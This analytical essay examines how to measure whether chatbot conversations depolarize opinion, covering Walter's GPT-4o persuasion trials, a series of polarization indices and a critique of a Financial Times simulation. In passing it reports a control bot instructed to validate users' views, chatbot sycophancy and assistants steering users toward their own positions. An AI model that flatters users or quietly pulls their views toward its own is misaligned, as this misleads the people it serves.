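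The paper and the dissertation also report different sample sizes. For the first trial, the paper reports 811 participants (393 treated and 418 control), while the dissertation reports 814, with one more treated participant and two more controls. The regression estimate of 0.39 is the same in both, and its degrees of freedom fit the smaller sample. For the second trial, the paper's introduction gives 838 participants and the dissertation uses 847. In total, 1,122 people finished, and 275 of them were assigned to persuade someone else, which leaves 847 recipients. The figure of 838 matches the number who also completed a money game at the end.

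### A bot, a paid stranger and a page of text

The second trial, in August 2025, tested whether the chatbot had any advantage over older methods. Participants rated the statement that the US should reduce the number of immigrants allowed to enter each year, from 1 (agree completely) to 7 (disagree completely), with 4 labelled "In between". Some then talked with a GPT-4o bot that had the same aim as before. Others talked with another participant from the opposite side of the scale, who had secretly been asked to move them toward 4 and would earn a dollar for changing their opinion. A third group read a page of text. The bot, the human persuaders and the page all had the same ten arguments, five for immigration and five for restricting it.

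Midpoint distance fell by 0.14 points after the AI chat, 0.10 after the human chat and 0.24 after the text. The fall after the human chat was not statistically significant, nor were the differences between the three groups' final distances. Walter summarizes the reductions as roughly 10 percentage points. If the groups started near 1.87, the average for the persuaders, the reductions were about 8, 5 and 13 percent.

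The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the methods work equally well. In a further analysis that adjusted for starting distance and other characteristics, both kinds of chat left people about 0.13 points further from the midpoint than the text did, with *p*-values just under 0.05. If any method had an edge, it was the text, which was also the cheapest. The text set out all ten arguments on both sides, whereas a typical AI conversation touched on four of them.

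None of these figures accounts for the drift toward the midpoint that can occur when people are asked the same question again, because the trial had no group that simply answered twice. The persuaders' own distance from the midpoint fell by 0.12 points, though nobody was told to moderate them, compared with 0.14 points for people who talked with the bot. Some of the persuaders' change may be genuine, since they had read the arguments and met an opponent, but it still makes the fall after an AI chat much less impressive.

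The persuaders' distance score also improved while their relations with the other side got worse. After the conversation they rated their understanding of the other side 6.3 points lower and their feelings toward it 2.9 points lower, and they considered the issue more important. The drop in warmth may partly reflect an unusually high starting point. Everyone assigned to a human chat knew in advance that they would meet a real person, and their thermometer ratings before the conversation were about nine points above those of the other two groups.

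People who talked with the bot became slightly more inclined to think that opponents share their moral values (up 2.9 points, *p* = 0.03). Their thermometer ratings rose by 2.5 points, but this change was not statistically significant. Self-rated understanding of opponents fell in all three groups, though not significantly after the AI chat. In a dictator game with one dollar at stake, each group gave an average of 20 to 25 cents to someone from the opposite side, with no significant differences between groups. The game could reliably detect only differences of about 7.5 cents or more, so it could have missed smaller ones.

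### Four design choices

Researchers who report a fall in midpoint distance have to decide what the midpoint stands for. In the first trial it stood for the existing policy, so a person who wanted exactly what the government was doing counted as unpolarized. In the September 2025 version of the paper, Walter called this "a debatable design choice" and gave two reasons for it: people tend to avoid risk and prefer the status quo, and option 4 would have been the most common answer if he had let people who chose it take part. In the December version, he added that most people agree depolarization is worthwhile until someone names a specific position as the goal, and that the centre of the scale is at least a neutral reference point.

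A target isn't neutral just because it is popular, though popularity is a sensible reason for choosing one that many people could accept. "The current level of support" in December 2024 was the policy of one administration in one month of a war, and the same words would describe a different policy after the next budget. Support for existing policy counts as depolarized in the trial that used this target but as polarized in the trial on immigration, where someone happy with existing immigration levels would disagree that the US should reduce them and therefore answer 5, 6 or 7.

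The second choice was to exclude everyone who began at 4. Walter explains that the bot would have had to keep these people where they were, so they would in effect have been control participants inside the treatment group. He accepts that the results apply only to the part of the public that was already off-centre. The exclusion also removed the people in whom a political conversation could create polarization, since those who begin at the midpoint can only move away from it. An assistant in ordinary use talks to them too, and neither trial could have detected harm to them. Leaving them out also makes both scores larger at the start, because people at 4 contribute nothing to the midpoint distance and pull each camp's average toward the centre.

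The third choice concerns the control bot in the first trial, which was instructed to make participants "feel validated in their opinions" and leave more confident in them, although Walter calls it neutral. It was told to offer facts that supported their view and to avoid raising doubts. Walter wanted both groups to spend the same time in a lively exchange about the same subject, so that only the attempt at persuasion differed. He concedes in the dissertation that the control bot might strengthen existing views, and one of the charts labels it the "Confirming Chatbot".

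This probably matters little for the main result. The control group's midpoint distance did not rise during the chat, so most of the 0.40 difference comes from movement in the treatment group. The control bot's flattery may still have kept some participants from drifting toward the centre, which would fit with the control group's later move in that direction. The effect on certainty is harder to interpret. Treatment participants, who had just heard arguments against their opinion, were slightly less sure of it than control participants, whose bot had just told them they were right. Comparing the two groups can't show how much of that gap comes from the treatment group losing certainty and how much from the control group gaining it. The same problem applies to the finding that people enjoyed and trusted the depolarizing bot less.

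Neither trial tested whether participants' beliefs became more accurate. Walter doesn't directly explain why, though in the September version he contrasts his topics with conspiracy theories, where the evidence settles which belief is right, and describes political opinions as normative. He had the arguments fact-checked and told both bots in the first trial to correct errors. But true statements can mislead when each person hears only some of them. The bot's instructions included the point that the US doesn't pay all that much, about 0.35 percent of its annual output, for participants who wanted less aid, and that it pays a lot, about $175 billion, for those who wanted more. Two people could leave these conversations with the same answer, 4, and opposite impressions of what the aid costs.

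Instead of testing people's knowledge, Walter asked them how much of the information they had already known. In the second trial, those who reported learning more moved further toward the midpoint, especially if they trusted the source, while enjoyment made no measurable difference. Informed convergence would produce this pattern, but people who have just changed their minds may also be inclined to say that they learned something. In a second regression in the paper, a variable labelled as learning has an effect of almost exactly the same size in the opposite direction. The most likely explanation is that Walter reversed the answers to the prior-knowledge question for one analysis but not the other.

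### What an answer at the midpoint means

Even if everyone agreed on a target, a person could answer at the centre of the scale without having reached it. Three people might answer "In between" on immigration. One wants a modest reduction. Another feels strongly that the country needs workers and just as strongly that its towns can't cope. The third has never thought about it. All three have a midpoint distance of 0, but only the first holds a moderate position.

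Survey researchers have found that the third kind of answer is common. In *Middle Alternatives Revisited* (2014), Patrick Sturgis, Caroline Roberts and Patten Smith asked people who had chosen "neither agree nor disagree" what they had meant. The great majority had no opinion and had apparently picked the middle option to avoid admitting it. Reclassifying these answers as "don't know" changed the substantive results. People who said they were more interested in the subject were more likely to hide their lack of an opinion this way, perhaps because they had more reason to be embarrassed.

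The number of people who choose a middle position also depends on the form of the question. In *The Measurement of a Middle Position in Attitude Surveys* (1980), Stanley Presser and Howard Schuman asked random halves of their samples the same questions with and without an explicit middle option. Many more people chose the middle position when the question offered it, while the balance between the two sides stayed much the same among everyone else. Measured by distance from the midpoint, the public would appear less polarized just because the questionnaire had changed.

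It takes two questions to distinguish people who are torn about an issue from people who are indifferent to it. In 1972, Kalman Kaplan proposed asking people to rate the favourable and unfavourable sides of an issue independently. Someone who rates the cases for and against immigration at 8 out of 10 each is balanced overall, and so is someone who rates both at 1. Kaplan's index of ambivalence subtracts the difference between the two ratings from their sum, which gives 16 for the first person and 2 for the second. An assistant that moved a committed partisan to two 8s would have given him a better grasp of the opposing case, while one that moved him to two 1s would have made him stop caring about the issue.

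Wording alone can also move the midpoint relative to a fixed opinion. A woman who wants immigration to stay exactly as it is will disagree that the country should reduce it and also that the country should increase it. On Walter's scale, where 7 means complete disagreement, her answer to the first statement puts her on the pro-immigration side, and her answer to the second puts her on the restrictive side. Her view is the same in both cases and doesn't determine which side of the centre she belongs on. The midpoint is a feature of the question, and there is no more reason to treat it as the correct answer than any other point on the scale.

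These ambiguities affect the most striking result of the first trial. After the chat, 7.5 times as many people chose option 4 in the treatment group as in the control group. Nobody had started at 4, so all of them had moved. Some may have decided that the current level of aid was about right. Others may have lost confidence in their old opinion without forming a new one, and 4 was the natural choice because the list had no "don't know" option. The slightly lower certainty in the treatment group is compatible with both explanations. Walter asked all participants how certain they were, so comparing the certainty of people who moved to 4 with that of people who stayed elsewhere would help to distinguish a changed view on aid from a loss of confidence.

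## Variance and the shape of the opinion distribution

Variance rises with any disagreement in a group, whether it lies between the camps or inside them. Splitting it into two parts shows which kind has changed:

total variance = between-camp variance + within-camp variance

The between-camp part of the variance is the average squared distance from each camp's mean to the overall mean. The within-camp part is the average variance inside the camps. Both averages weight each camp by its size, so the two parts add up exactly to the total variance.

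Before their conversations, the eight people in the earlier example averaged 2 in camp A and 8 in camp B. Both means were 3 points from the overall mean of 5, so the between-camp variance was 9. Adding the within-camp variance of 2 gives a total variance of 11. The table repeats the two earlier outcomes and adds a third, in which everyone in camp A answers 2 and everyone in camp B answers 8.

| | Camp A | Camp B | Total variance | Between camps | Within camps |
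|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0, 2, 2, 4 | 6, 8, 8, 10 | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Outcome 1 | 1, 3, 3, 5 | 5, 7, 7, 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Outcome 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Outcome 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

In outcome 3, total variance falls by 18 percent, but only because all disagreement inside the camps has gone. The camps are exactly as far apart as before, and their most moderate members, who started 2 points apart, are now 6 points apart. A researcher who reported only the fall in variance could call this depolarization. The two simpler scores, the camp gap and the midpoint distance, at least show no change.

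Political scientists rely heavily on such single scores. Mehlhaff (2023), in *A Group-Based Approach to Measuring Polarization*, reviewed 322 articles from eight journals and found that 57 percent measured a difference (between people, between group averages or from the midpoint) and 14 percent measured variance or something like it. He proposes dividing the between-camp variance by the total variance. For the eight people, this coefficient starts at 0.82, falls to 0.67 in outcome 1 and rises to 1 in outcomes 2 and 3, where each camp has become uniform. But it would also be 1 if everyone in one camp answered 4.9 and everyone in the other answered 5.1. Small samples also inflate the coefficient. Two camps of four people drawn from the same population would score 0.14 on average, and Mehlhaff supplies a correction for this.

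Chance and careless answering can also change a variance without any change in people's views. With 400 people in each group and bell-shaped answers, the variances of the conversation group and the control group will typically differ by about 10 percent even if the conversation did nothing. Now suppose half of the within-camp variance of 2 comes from people answering hastily. If a conversation makes them think harder and halves that part, the within-camp variance drops to 1.5, which looks like a loss of variety. Both problems apply to variance results from conversations with language models and from deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens discusses an issue before answering.

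### The choice of camps

The total variance doesn't depend on how people are sorted into camps, but its division into between-camp and within-camp variance does. Suppose that the people who answered 0, 2, 8 and 10 are under 40 and that the other four, who answered 2, 4, 6 and 8, are older. Both age groups average 5, so the between-camp variance is 0 and the within-camp variance is 11, even though sorting the same answers by party would show a deep division.

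Dividing the same sample into more camps moves variance from the within-camp part to the between-camp part. If each camp of four is split into two factions (0 and 2, 2 and 4, 6 and 8, 8 and 10), the between-camp part rises from 9 to 10 and the within-camp part falls from 2 to 1. The between-camp part also depends on the camps' relative sizes. With two camps, it equals the product of their shares of the sample times the square of the gap between their means. For equal camps 6 points apart, that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 36 = 9. If one camp made up a tenth of the sample and the gap stayed the same, the between-camp part would be 3.24, so a study that recruited few conservatives would report less division than one that recruited many.

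Some researchers use an algorithm to define the camps by grouping people with similar answers. This helps where party labels fit badly, but running the algorithm again after the conversations can hide changes in opinion. Suppose the person at 4 in camp A and the person at 6 in camp B swap positions. With the original camps, the between-camp variance falls from 9 to 6.25 and the within-camp variance rises from 2 to 4.75, because each camp now has a member on the other side. If the algorithm redraws the camps from the new answers, it will move these two people to the opposite camps, and the variances will again be 9 and 2. An experimenter can avoid this by assigning people to camps before the conversations and keeping those assignments afterward.

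### Scoring the shape without camps

Other indices need no camps because they use only the number of people at each answer. Researchers use Sarle's bimodality coefficient, named after the statistician Warren Sarle, to detect whether a distribution has more than one peak:

(skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

Skewness measures how lopsided the answers are. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of their distances from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it is lowest when people form two equal clusters. The bimodality coefficient combines the two measures by adding one to the square of the skewness and dividing the result by the kurtosis. It is about 0.55 for a flat distribution, and researchers take higher values as a sign of two or more peaks.

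The bimodality coefficient is at its maximum of 1 whenever people give exactly two different answers. A group with fifty people at 4 and fifty at 6 scores 1, and so does a group with 99 people at 0 and one at 10, even though it is close to unanimous. In *Quantifying Polarization*, Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues (2025) applied the coefficient to 117,457 comment sections under political YouTube videos from 2020, after estimating each commenter's politics from the channels they commented on. The coefficient classified 78 percent of the sections as having more than one peak, while Hartigan's dip test found significant evidence of more than one peak in 3 percent. Di Martino and colleagues suspect that the coefficient misclassified lopsided distributions as divided ones.

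Van Der Eijk (2001), in *Measuring Agreement in Ordered Rating Scales*, proposed a coefficient of agreement, *A*, which runs from −1 (half the people at each end of the scale) to 1 (everyone gives the same answer). To compute it, one first slices the histogram into layers in which every occupied answer has the same number of people. Then one goes through every set of three answers in each layer, in scale order. A set with an empty answer between two occupied ones counts against agreement, and a set with two occupied answers and an empty one to their left or right counts in favour. If the scale has *K* possible answers, *S* of which are occupied in the layer, and there are *F* sets in favour and *G* against, then

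*U* = [(*K* − 2)*F* − (*K* − 1)*G*] / [(*K* − 2)(*F* + *G*)]

*A* = *U* × [1 − (*S* − 1)/(*K* − 1)]

The final score averages the layers' scores, weighted by the number of people in each layer. Outcome 2 has only one layer, with 3 and 7 occupied. Three empty answers lie between them and six lie outside, so *U* is (9 × 6 − 10 × 3)/81, or 0.30, and *A* is 0.27. Researchers often convert *A* to a polarization score, (1 − *A*)/2, on which a flat distribution gets 0.5. Outcome 2 gets 0.37, which suggests moderate agreement, although the group consists of two separate blocs. According to the documentation of agrmt, a software package that computes *A*, the coefficient also does not show which answer is most common. An assistant that moved a unanimous public from 2 to 8 would leave *A* at 1.

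The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray published their index in 1994 to study incomes. They assumed that a person's antagonism toward someone else grows with the distance between them (alienation) and with the number of people who share the person's own position (identification). Polarization is the sum over all pairs:

Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ¹⁺ᵅ pⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

Here pᵢ is the share of people at answer xᵢ, and α, which can be up to about 1.6, sets the strength of identification. In this formula, people identify only with those who give exactly the same answer, so someone at 2 does not identify at all with people at 3. The score therefore depends on how finely the scale divides opinion, since hardly anyone shares an exact position on a slider from 0 to 100.

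Lee and Sobel (2024), in *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index*, start from two requirements. A measure should not fall when people move outward from the centre, or when people on the same side of the centre move closer together while their average stays the same. Outcome 3 is a case of the latter, and variance fails the requirement because it drops from 11 to 9. Their own index is based on how far the lower half of the answers would have to move to reach the bottom of the scale, and the upper half to reach the top. With the scale running from 0 to 1, it is

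1 − 2^(1/*p*) × *W*

where *W* is the average of these distances if *p* = 1, and the square root of their average square if *p* = 2. The choice of *p* matters. When Lee and Sobel compared attitudes to compulsory COVID-19 vaccination in 11 countries, France came out more polarized than China with *p* = 1 and less polarized with *p* = 2. With *p* = 2, people who all answer at the centre score 0.29, while people who all answer at one end score 0. Lee and Sobel think this reasonable because extreme opinions are harder to change, but it means that the index can register polarization among people who agree completely.

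Aranda, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure*, define polarization as the least effort it would take to bring everyone to a single position *y*:

minimum over *y* of Σᵢ pᵢᵅ |xᵢ − y|ᵝ

Raising α gives more weight to large groups, and raising β gives more weight to long moves. The formula gives the variance when α = 1 and β = 2, and half the Wasserstein index for *p* = 1 when both are 1. Aranda and colleagues recommend α = 2 and β = 1.15.

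Giving large groups extra weight can make a polarization score fall when people move to an extreme. In a worked example with α = β = 2, 40 people are at 0.25 and 60 are at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. If one of the 60 moves to 1, the score falls because the large group has lost a member and a single person carries almost no weight at the new position. The score exceeds its starting value only when more than about 17 people have moved. An assistant that drove ten of the 60 to the extreme would therefore appear to reduce polarization.

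The next table shows all of these measures for the eight people. If half of them answered 0 and half answered 10, the group would score 1 on every measure except variance.

| | Before | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 11 | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Sarle's coefficient | 0.61 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Van der Eijk, (1 − *A*)/2 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Esteban and Ray, α = 1 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
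| Wasserstein index, *p* = 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Wasserstein index, *p* = 2 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Minimal effort, α = 2, β = 1.15 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.56 |

All seven scores fall in outcome 1. In outcome 3, variance falls, the Wasserstein index with *p* = 1 stays the same, and the other five rise. In outcome 2, variance, Van der Eijk's coefficient and both versions of the Wasserstein index fall, while Sarle's coefficient, Esteban and Ray's index and minimal effort rise. The scores disagree because the camps in outcome 2 moved closer together and became uniform, and the formulas weight these two changes differently. A researcher who chose the index after seeing the data could report either a rise or a fall in polarization.

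A rise in Esteban and Ray's index can be a sign that the range of opinion within each camp has narrowed. A fall is harder to interpret, because the index is lowest when everyone gives the same answer, whatever the reason.

### Comparing the indices with expert judgment

One way to choose between the formulas is to ask people who study polarization what they mean by it. For *A New Opinion Polarization Index Developed by Integrating Expert Judgments*, Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima (2021) invited 294 researchers who had published on polarization, and 60 took part, most of them political scientists. They rated how polarized each of 15 histograms was, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely). Each histogram showed 100 opinions on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

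Variance doesn't take account of which side of the neutral point an answer falls on, but Koudenburg and colleagues expected this to affect how polarized a group looks. In one of their histograms, the numbers of people at the five answers are 40, 11, 28, 19 and 2. In another they are 7, 38, 8, 37 and 10. They thought observers would hardly see the first as polarized, since it mostly separates strong opponents from neutral people, but would readily see two opposing camps in the second. Yet the first has the higher variance, 1.52 compared with 1.43.

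Their index weights every possible pair of people by their psychological distance, estimated from the experts' ratings. *A Polarized Discourse*, a study that uses the index, lists the weights. Pairs on the same side of neutral, or with one neutral member, get 0. A pair who answered 2 and 4 gets 1.07, a pair three points apart gets 1.35, and a pair at opposite ends gets 1.98. The index is the sum of these weights, each multiplied by the percentage of pairs of that kind. The two histograms score 29 and 51, in the order that Koudenburg and colleagues expected.

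They report that it predicted the experts' scores better than the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), Van der Eijk's measure or Esteban and Ray's. This is limited support for the index, because its weights were estimated from expert ratings, which gives it an advantage in predicting them. In practice it is often close to a measure of simple spread. In *A Polarized Discourse*, where participants estimated how opinion was distributed among Australians, its correlation with the standard deviation was about 0.88. Aranda and colleagues also point out a serious gap, which is that the index is 0 if nobody is on one side of neutral. Suppose half the public strongly disagrees with a policy and half strongly agrees. If an assistant moves all the supporters to neutral, the index falls from 100 to 0, although half the public is still strongly opposed.

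Aranda and colleagues used the same 15 histograms to test how well each formula reproduced the experts' ranking. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The minimal-effort measure with its recommended settings and Esteban and Ray's index with α = 0.8 both scored about 0.89. The simplest minimal-effort version, with both exponents at 1, scored 0.77, and Van der Eijk's measure scored 0.67. Esteban and Ray's index fell to 0.52 when α was 1.6, so the choice of α mattered more than the choice between this index and another measure.

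These differences are less decisive than they look. Fifteen histograms make only 105 pairs, and the step from 0.77 to 0.89 amounts to about six of them. Aranda and colleagues also chose the exponents that best fit these same histograms. The experts were told that a public in full agreement scores 0, wherever on the scale it agrees. Their ratings can show which formula matches their use of the word "polarized", but not whether a loss of variety is healthy.

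### The challenge to Esteban and Ray's axioms

Esteban and Ray derived their formula from axioms, conditions they thought any measure of polarization should meet, rather than choosing it to fit anyone's ratings. Polarization should rise when two small neighbouring groups merge opposite a large one, when a middle group moves away from the larger of two outer groups and toward the smaller, and when people leave the middle in equal numbers for the two extremes. They also required that multiplying the size of every group by the same number should never change which of two societies is more polarized. They concluded that, among measures that add up antagonism between pairs of people, only theirs met all these conditions.

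Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025), in *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization*, argue that this conclusion depends on assuming that people are infinitely divisible, so that a group can be smaller than one person. If groups consist of whole people, many more formulas satisfy the same axioms, suitably restated. Identification must still be a power of group size, but alienation can be any function of distance, such as its square, that starts at 0 and never grows more slowly as the distance increases.

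They also show where the original index gives strange results. If three equal groups sit at the two ends and the middle of a scale, and the people in the middle group then spread over several positions very close to the two ends, one would expect polarization to rise because the middle has emptied. But for any α of 0.3 or more, the original index falls, because the people who moved now share an exact position with hardly anyone. With squared distance, the index rises for every α that Esteban and Ray allow.

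The same substitution changes the result for outcome 2. With α = 1 and plain distance, the eight people's score rises from 0.28 to 0.40. With squared distance, it is 0.16 both before and after. So whether outcome 2 makes a public more polarized depends on how steeply people's antagonism toward one another grows with their disagreement, which the axioms don't specify. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol therefore advise researchers to choose a function that fits what they believe about antagonism in the case they are studying.

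### Positions that disappear

None of these indices counts how many different positions people hold. Suppose 100 residents say how much of a street should be given to cars, from 0 (none) to 10 (all). Forty-eight answer 3, forty-eight answer 7, and four answer 5. After talking with an assistant, two of the four adopt 3 and two adopt 7. Nobody holds the compromise position any more, so the number of positions has fallen from three to two, yet the variance has risen slightly, from 3.84 to 4. Anyone who used variance to measure variety would wrongly conclude that variety had increased slightly.

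Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), does reflect the loss. It is −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of people at each position, and it is larger when people spread more evenly over more positions. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of positions, which is the number of equally popular positions that would produce the same entropy. Among the residents, this number falls from 2.3 to 2.

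The eight people start with an effective number of 5.7. It falls to 4.8 in outcome 1, to 2 in outcomes 2 and 3, and to 1 if everyone answers 5. It falls in outcome 1 only because one member of each camp now answers 5. Within each camp, the effective number starts at 2.8, stays there in outcome 1, and falls to 1 in outcomes 2 and 3. The effective number is therefore worth calculating for each camp as well as for the whole group.

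Entropy doesn't measure the distance between opinions. A public split evenly between 4 and 5 has the same effective number as one split evenly between 0 and 10, so entropy can't replace the camp gap. It also gives little weight to very rare positions. When a view held by one person in a thousand disappears, the effective number falls by less than 1 percent, though this is the kind of dissent Mill most wanted to protect. A count of occupied positions would show the loss, but it rises with the number of people surveyed, so the conversation and control groups have to be the same size. No calculation can recover a position that the questionnaire left out. A resident who wants to close the street to cars only on Sundays has to pick a number on the scale, so her idea is missing from the data even before she talks to an assistant.

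### Unusual combinations of views

People's opinions can also become less varied across issues while the distribution of answers to each question stays the same. Suppose 100 people say whether they support stricter gun laws and whether they support more immigration. At first, 30 support both, 30 oppose both, and 40 support one but not the other, divided evenly between the two. Later, 45 support both, 45 oppose both, and 10 have a mixed view, again divided evenly. Each question still splits the public 50 to 50, so its variance, entropy and every shape index are unchanged. But a person's view on guns now matches their view on immigration 90% of the time, up from 60%, and the number of people with a mixed view has fallen by three quarters.

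Paul DiMaggio, John Evans and Bethany Bryson called this kind of connection between opinions "constraint" in a 1996 study of American attitudes. As Lee and Sobel explain, they measured it with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that psychologists use to check whether the questions in a test measure the same thing. For *k* questions on a common scale with an average correlation of *r*, it is

*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

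In the example, the correlation between the two answers rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and alpha from 0.33 to 0.89. The effective number of combinations, calculated like the effective number of positions, drops from 3.9 to 2.8.

DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson found little evidence that constraint had grown between 1972 and 1994. Lee and Sobel review later work that found correlations between Americans' opinions rose from 2004 to 2016, and Canadians' rose moderately from 1993 to 2019. These increases began well before people could discuss politics with ChatGPT, so a long study of an assistant's users would need a comparison group to separate the assistant's influence from a trend already under way. Starnini and colleagues likewise list alignment across issues separately from polarization, since a researcher can observe polarization on a single question.

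Greater constraint is sometimes an improvement, as when someone notices that two of her opinions rest on contradictory assumptions and gives one up. But an assistant that gave each user her own party's usual line would also increase constraint. Alpha can't distinguish these cases. It is also undefined if everyone gives the same answers, because no differences are left to correlate. In that case the effective number of combinations would be 1, which at least shows that the variety has gone.

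Most of the chatbot experiments described so far measured opinion change only on the issue each participant discussed. To find out whether an assistant makes people's views more predictable, researchers would have to ask about several issues before and after the conversations, including some that were not discussed.

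## Movement toward the assistant's own position

Every score so far uses only people's answers, so none can show whether an assistant drew those answers toward its own view. To find that out, researchers also have to place the assistant's expressed view on the same scale. If a user starts at *x* and the assistant argues for *m*, the simplest model of the user's position after the conversation is

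x′ = x + λ(m − x)

The pull toward the assistant, λ, is how far the user moves toward the assistant's position, as a share of the initial distance between them. A user who starts at 8, talks with an assistant at 5 and ends at 7.4 has moved 0.6 points of the initial 3-point distance, so λ is 0.2.

Walter's first trial gives a real estimate of the pull toward the assistant's position, because his bot had instructions to tell everyone that it considered option 4 best. His treatment group finished about 20 percent closer to 4 than the control group, so the pull was roughly 0.2. That average includes the majority who did not move.

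Estimating the pull also requires a control group, because people near the ends of a scale tend to drift away from them anyway. Suppose someone at 10 talks with an assistant at 5 and ends at 9, while similar people in the control group end at 9.7. The conversation accounts for only 0.7 points of the change. Dividing that by the initial 5-point gap gives a pull of 0.14 rather than 0.2.

### An assistant that adapts to its users

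An assistant may argue for different positions with different people. The simplest description of this is

m = a + bx

where *b* is how many points the assistant's position rises when the user's position rises by one, and *a* sets its general leaning. With *b* = 0, the assistant tells everyone the same thing. Substituting this into the first formula gives

x′ = λa + (1 − λ + λb)x

The term λa is the same for every user, so it can't change how far apart users are. The factor in brackets multiplies the difference between any two users, and therefore also the camp gap and the standard deviation. The variance is multiplied by the square of that factor.

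The table uses a pull of 0.2 and an assistant whose own position is 5. The second and third columns show a user who starts at 8. The last column assumes that the pull stays the same in every conversation.

| *b* | Assistant's position | User afterward | Spread after one conversation | Spread after ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7.4 | × 0.8 | × 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.7 | × 0.9 | × 0.35 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | × 1 | × 1 |
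| 1.2 | 8.6 | 8.12 | × 1.04 | × 1.48 |

Opinions become less varied when *b* is below 1 and more varied when it is above 1, at least until people reach the ends of the scale. When *b* is 1, the spread stays the same but the average can still move. For example, an assistant that always takes a position half a point to the left of its user (*a* = −0.5) moves everyone 0.1 points to the left per conversation, or one point after ten. This shift would not change the variance or the camp gap.

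Suppose an assistant has a default position *c* and moves a share *b* of the distance from *c* to the user's view *x*. It then argues for *c* + *b*(*x* − *c*). If it moves toward users but never past them, *b* is between 0 and 1, and the assistant still narrows the range of opinion unless it adopts each user's view completely (*b* = 1). To widen the range, it has to argue for positions further from *c* than its users' own, for example by giving someone at 8 the arguments of someone at 8.6.

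A single value of *b* can be misleading about what happens within the camps. Suppose an assistant guesses which camp each of the eight people belongs to and presents that camp's average position, 2 or 8, to everyone in it. With a pull of 0.2, the gap between the camps stays at 6 while the variance within each camp falls from 2 to 1.28. A researcher who estimated *b* from all eight people together would get 0.82 and conclude that the assistant adapts closely to its users, even though *b* is 0 within each camp.

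The pull can also differ between camps, even when the assistant says the same thing to everyone. If camp A trusts an assistant that argues for 0 and camp B ignores it, a pull of 0.2 on camp A moves its average from 2 to 1.6 and widens the gap between the camps from 6 to 6.4.

### The *Financial Times* simulation

In a *Financial Times* article of 28 March 2026, the columnist John Burn-Murdoch argued that AI may have the opposite effect on politics from social media, which he considers polarizing. He used data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, quotes his main results. All the chatbots he tested nudged people away from the most extreme positions. On average, xAI's Grok guided conversations toward the centre-right, while OpenAI's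 GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek guided them toward the centre-left.

Burn-Murdoch qualified this himself, noting that Grok moved hardliners on the right toward the centre but pushed most people to the right, while the other three chatbots moved most people slightly to the left. Kotran (November 2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, credited the article with inspiring his argument that chatbots draw people away from the polarizing fringe.

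James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, writes in a critical UnHerd article (2026) that Burn-Murdoch used a language model to create simulated users, gave half of them opinions based on survey data and had them discuss politics with the chatbots. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new position as 80 percent of the user's initial opinion plus 20 percent of the chatbot's response.

If this account is right, the simulation is the pull model with λ fixed at 0.2. The conversations determine *m*, but the change in opinion comes from the averaging, which narrows the spread whenever *b* is below 1. The spread would shrink by 20 percent with *b* = 0 and by 10 percent with *b* = 0.5. A finding that chatbots moderate opinion would then mean that their answers varied less than users' opinions, and the size of the effect would be that difference multiplied by an assumed pull.

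Burn-Murdoch could find each chatbot's *a* and *b* this way. The chatbot would leave a user unmoved at the position *a*/(1 − *b*), which is right of centre for Grok and left of centre for the others. This difference undermines his claim that the models' underlying dynamics push them toward "objective reality", because chatbots that move people toward different positions can't all be moving them toward the truth. Many policy questions also have no single true answer. His claim fits better with his finding that chatbots almost never endorse conspiracy theories about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism.

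Rosen-Birch objects to the 20 percent figure. Burn-Murdoch supported it with a study in *Science* by the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, but that study tested models instructed to persuade, and Rosen-Birch sees nothing in it to justify assuming a uniform shift among ordinary users. This is a good objection to the size of the effect but not to its direction, since any pull between 0 and 1 narrows the spread if *b* is below 1.

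Assuming the same pull for everyone also misrepresents who moves. If everyone moves 20 percent of the way to 5, nobody remains at 0. If a third of people move 60 percent of the way and the rest don't move, the average pull is the same, but two thirds of the people at 0 stay there. The second pattern is closer to what Walter observed.

UnHerd also objects that the simulation ignores sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users and agree with them. Sycophancy raises *b*, but it would have to raise *b* to 1 to prevent narrowing entirely, and the chatbots evidently were not that sycophantic with Burn-Murdoch's simulated users. They might be more sycophantic with real users, who return to the same assistant for months and tell it about themselves.

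Simulated users can have biases of their own. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2026) separates three biases in conversations between language models. The models lean toward their default stance on the topic, toward agreeing with whatever statement the prompt contains, and toward the position of whoever speaks first. A simulated user without an assigned opinion would presumably express its model's default, so part of Burn-Murdoch's exercise may have compared one model's defaults with another's.

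Simulations can also produce the opposite result. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, the share of neutral agents fell from 40 percent to 22.5 percent on partisan alignment, 5.1 percent on an abortion ban and 0.4 percent on gun control, as the others split into left and right camps. Those agents talked with one another rather than with a single assistant, which shows how much a simulation's outcome depends on who talks to whom.

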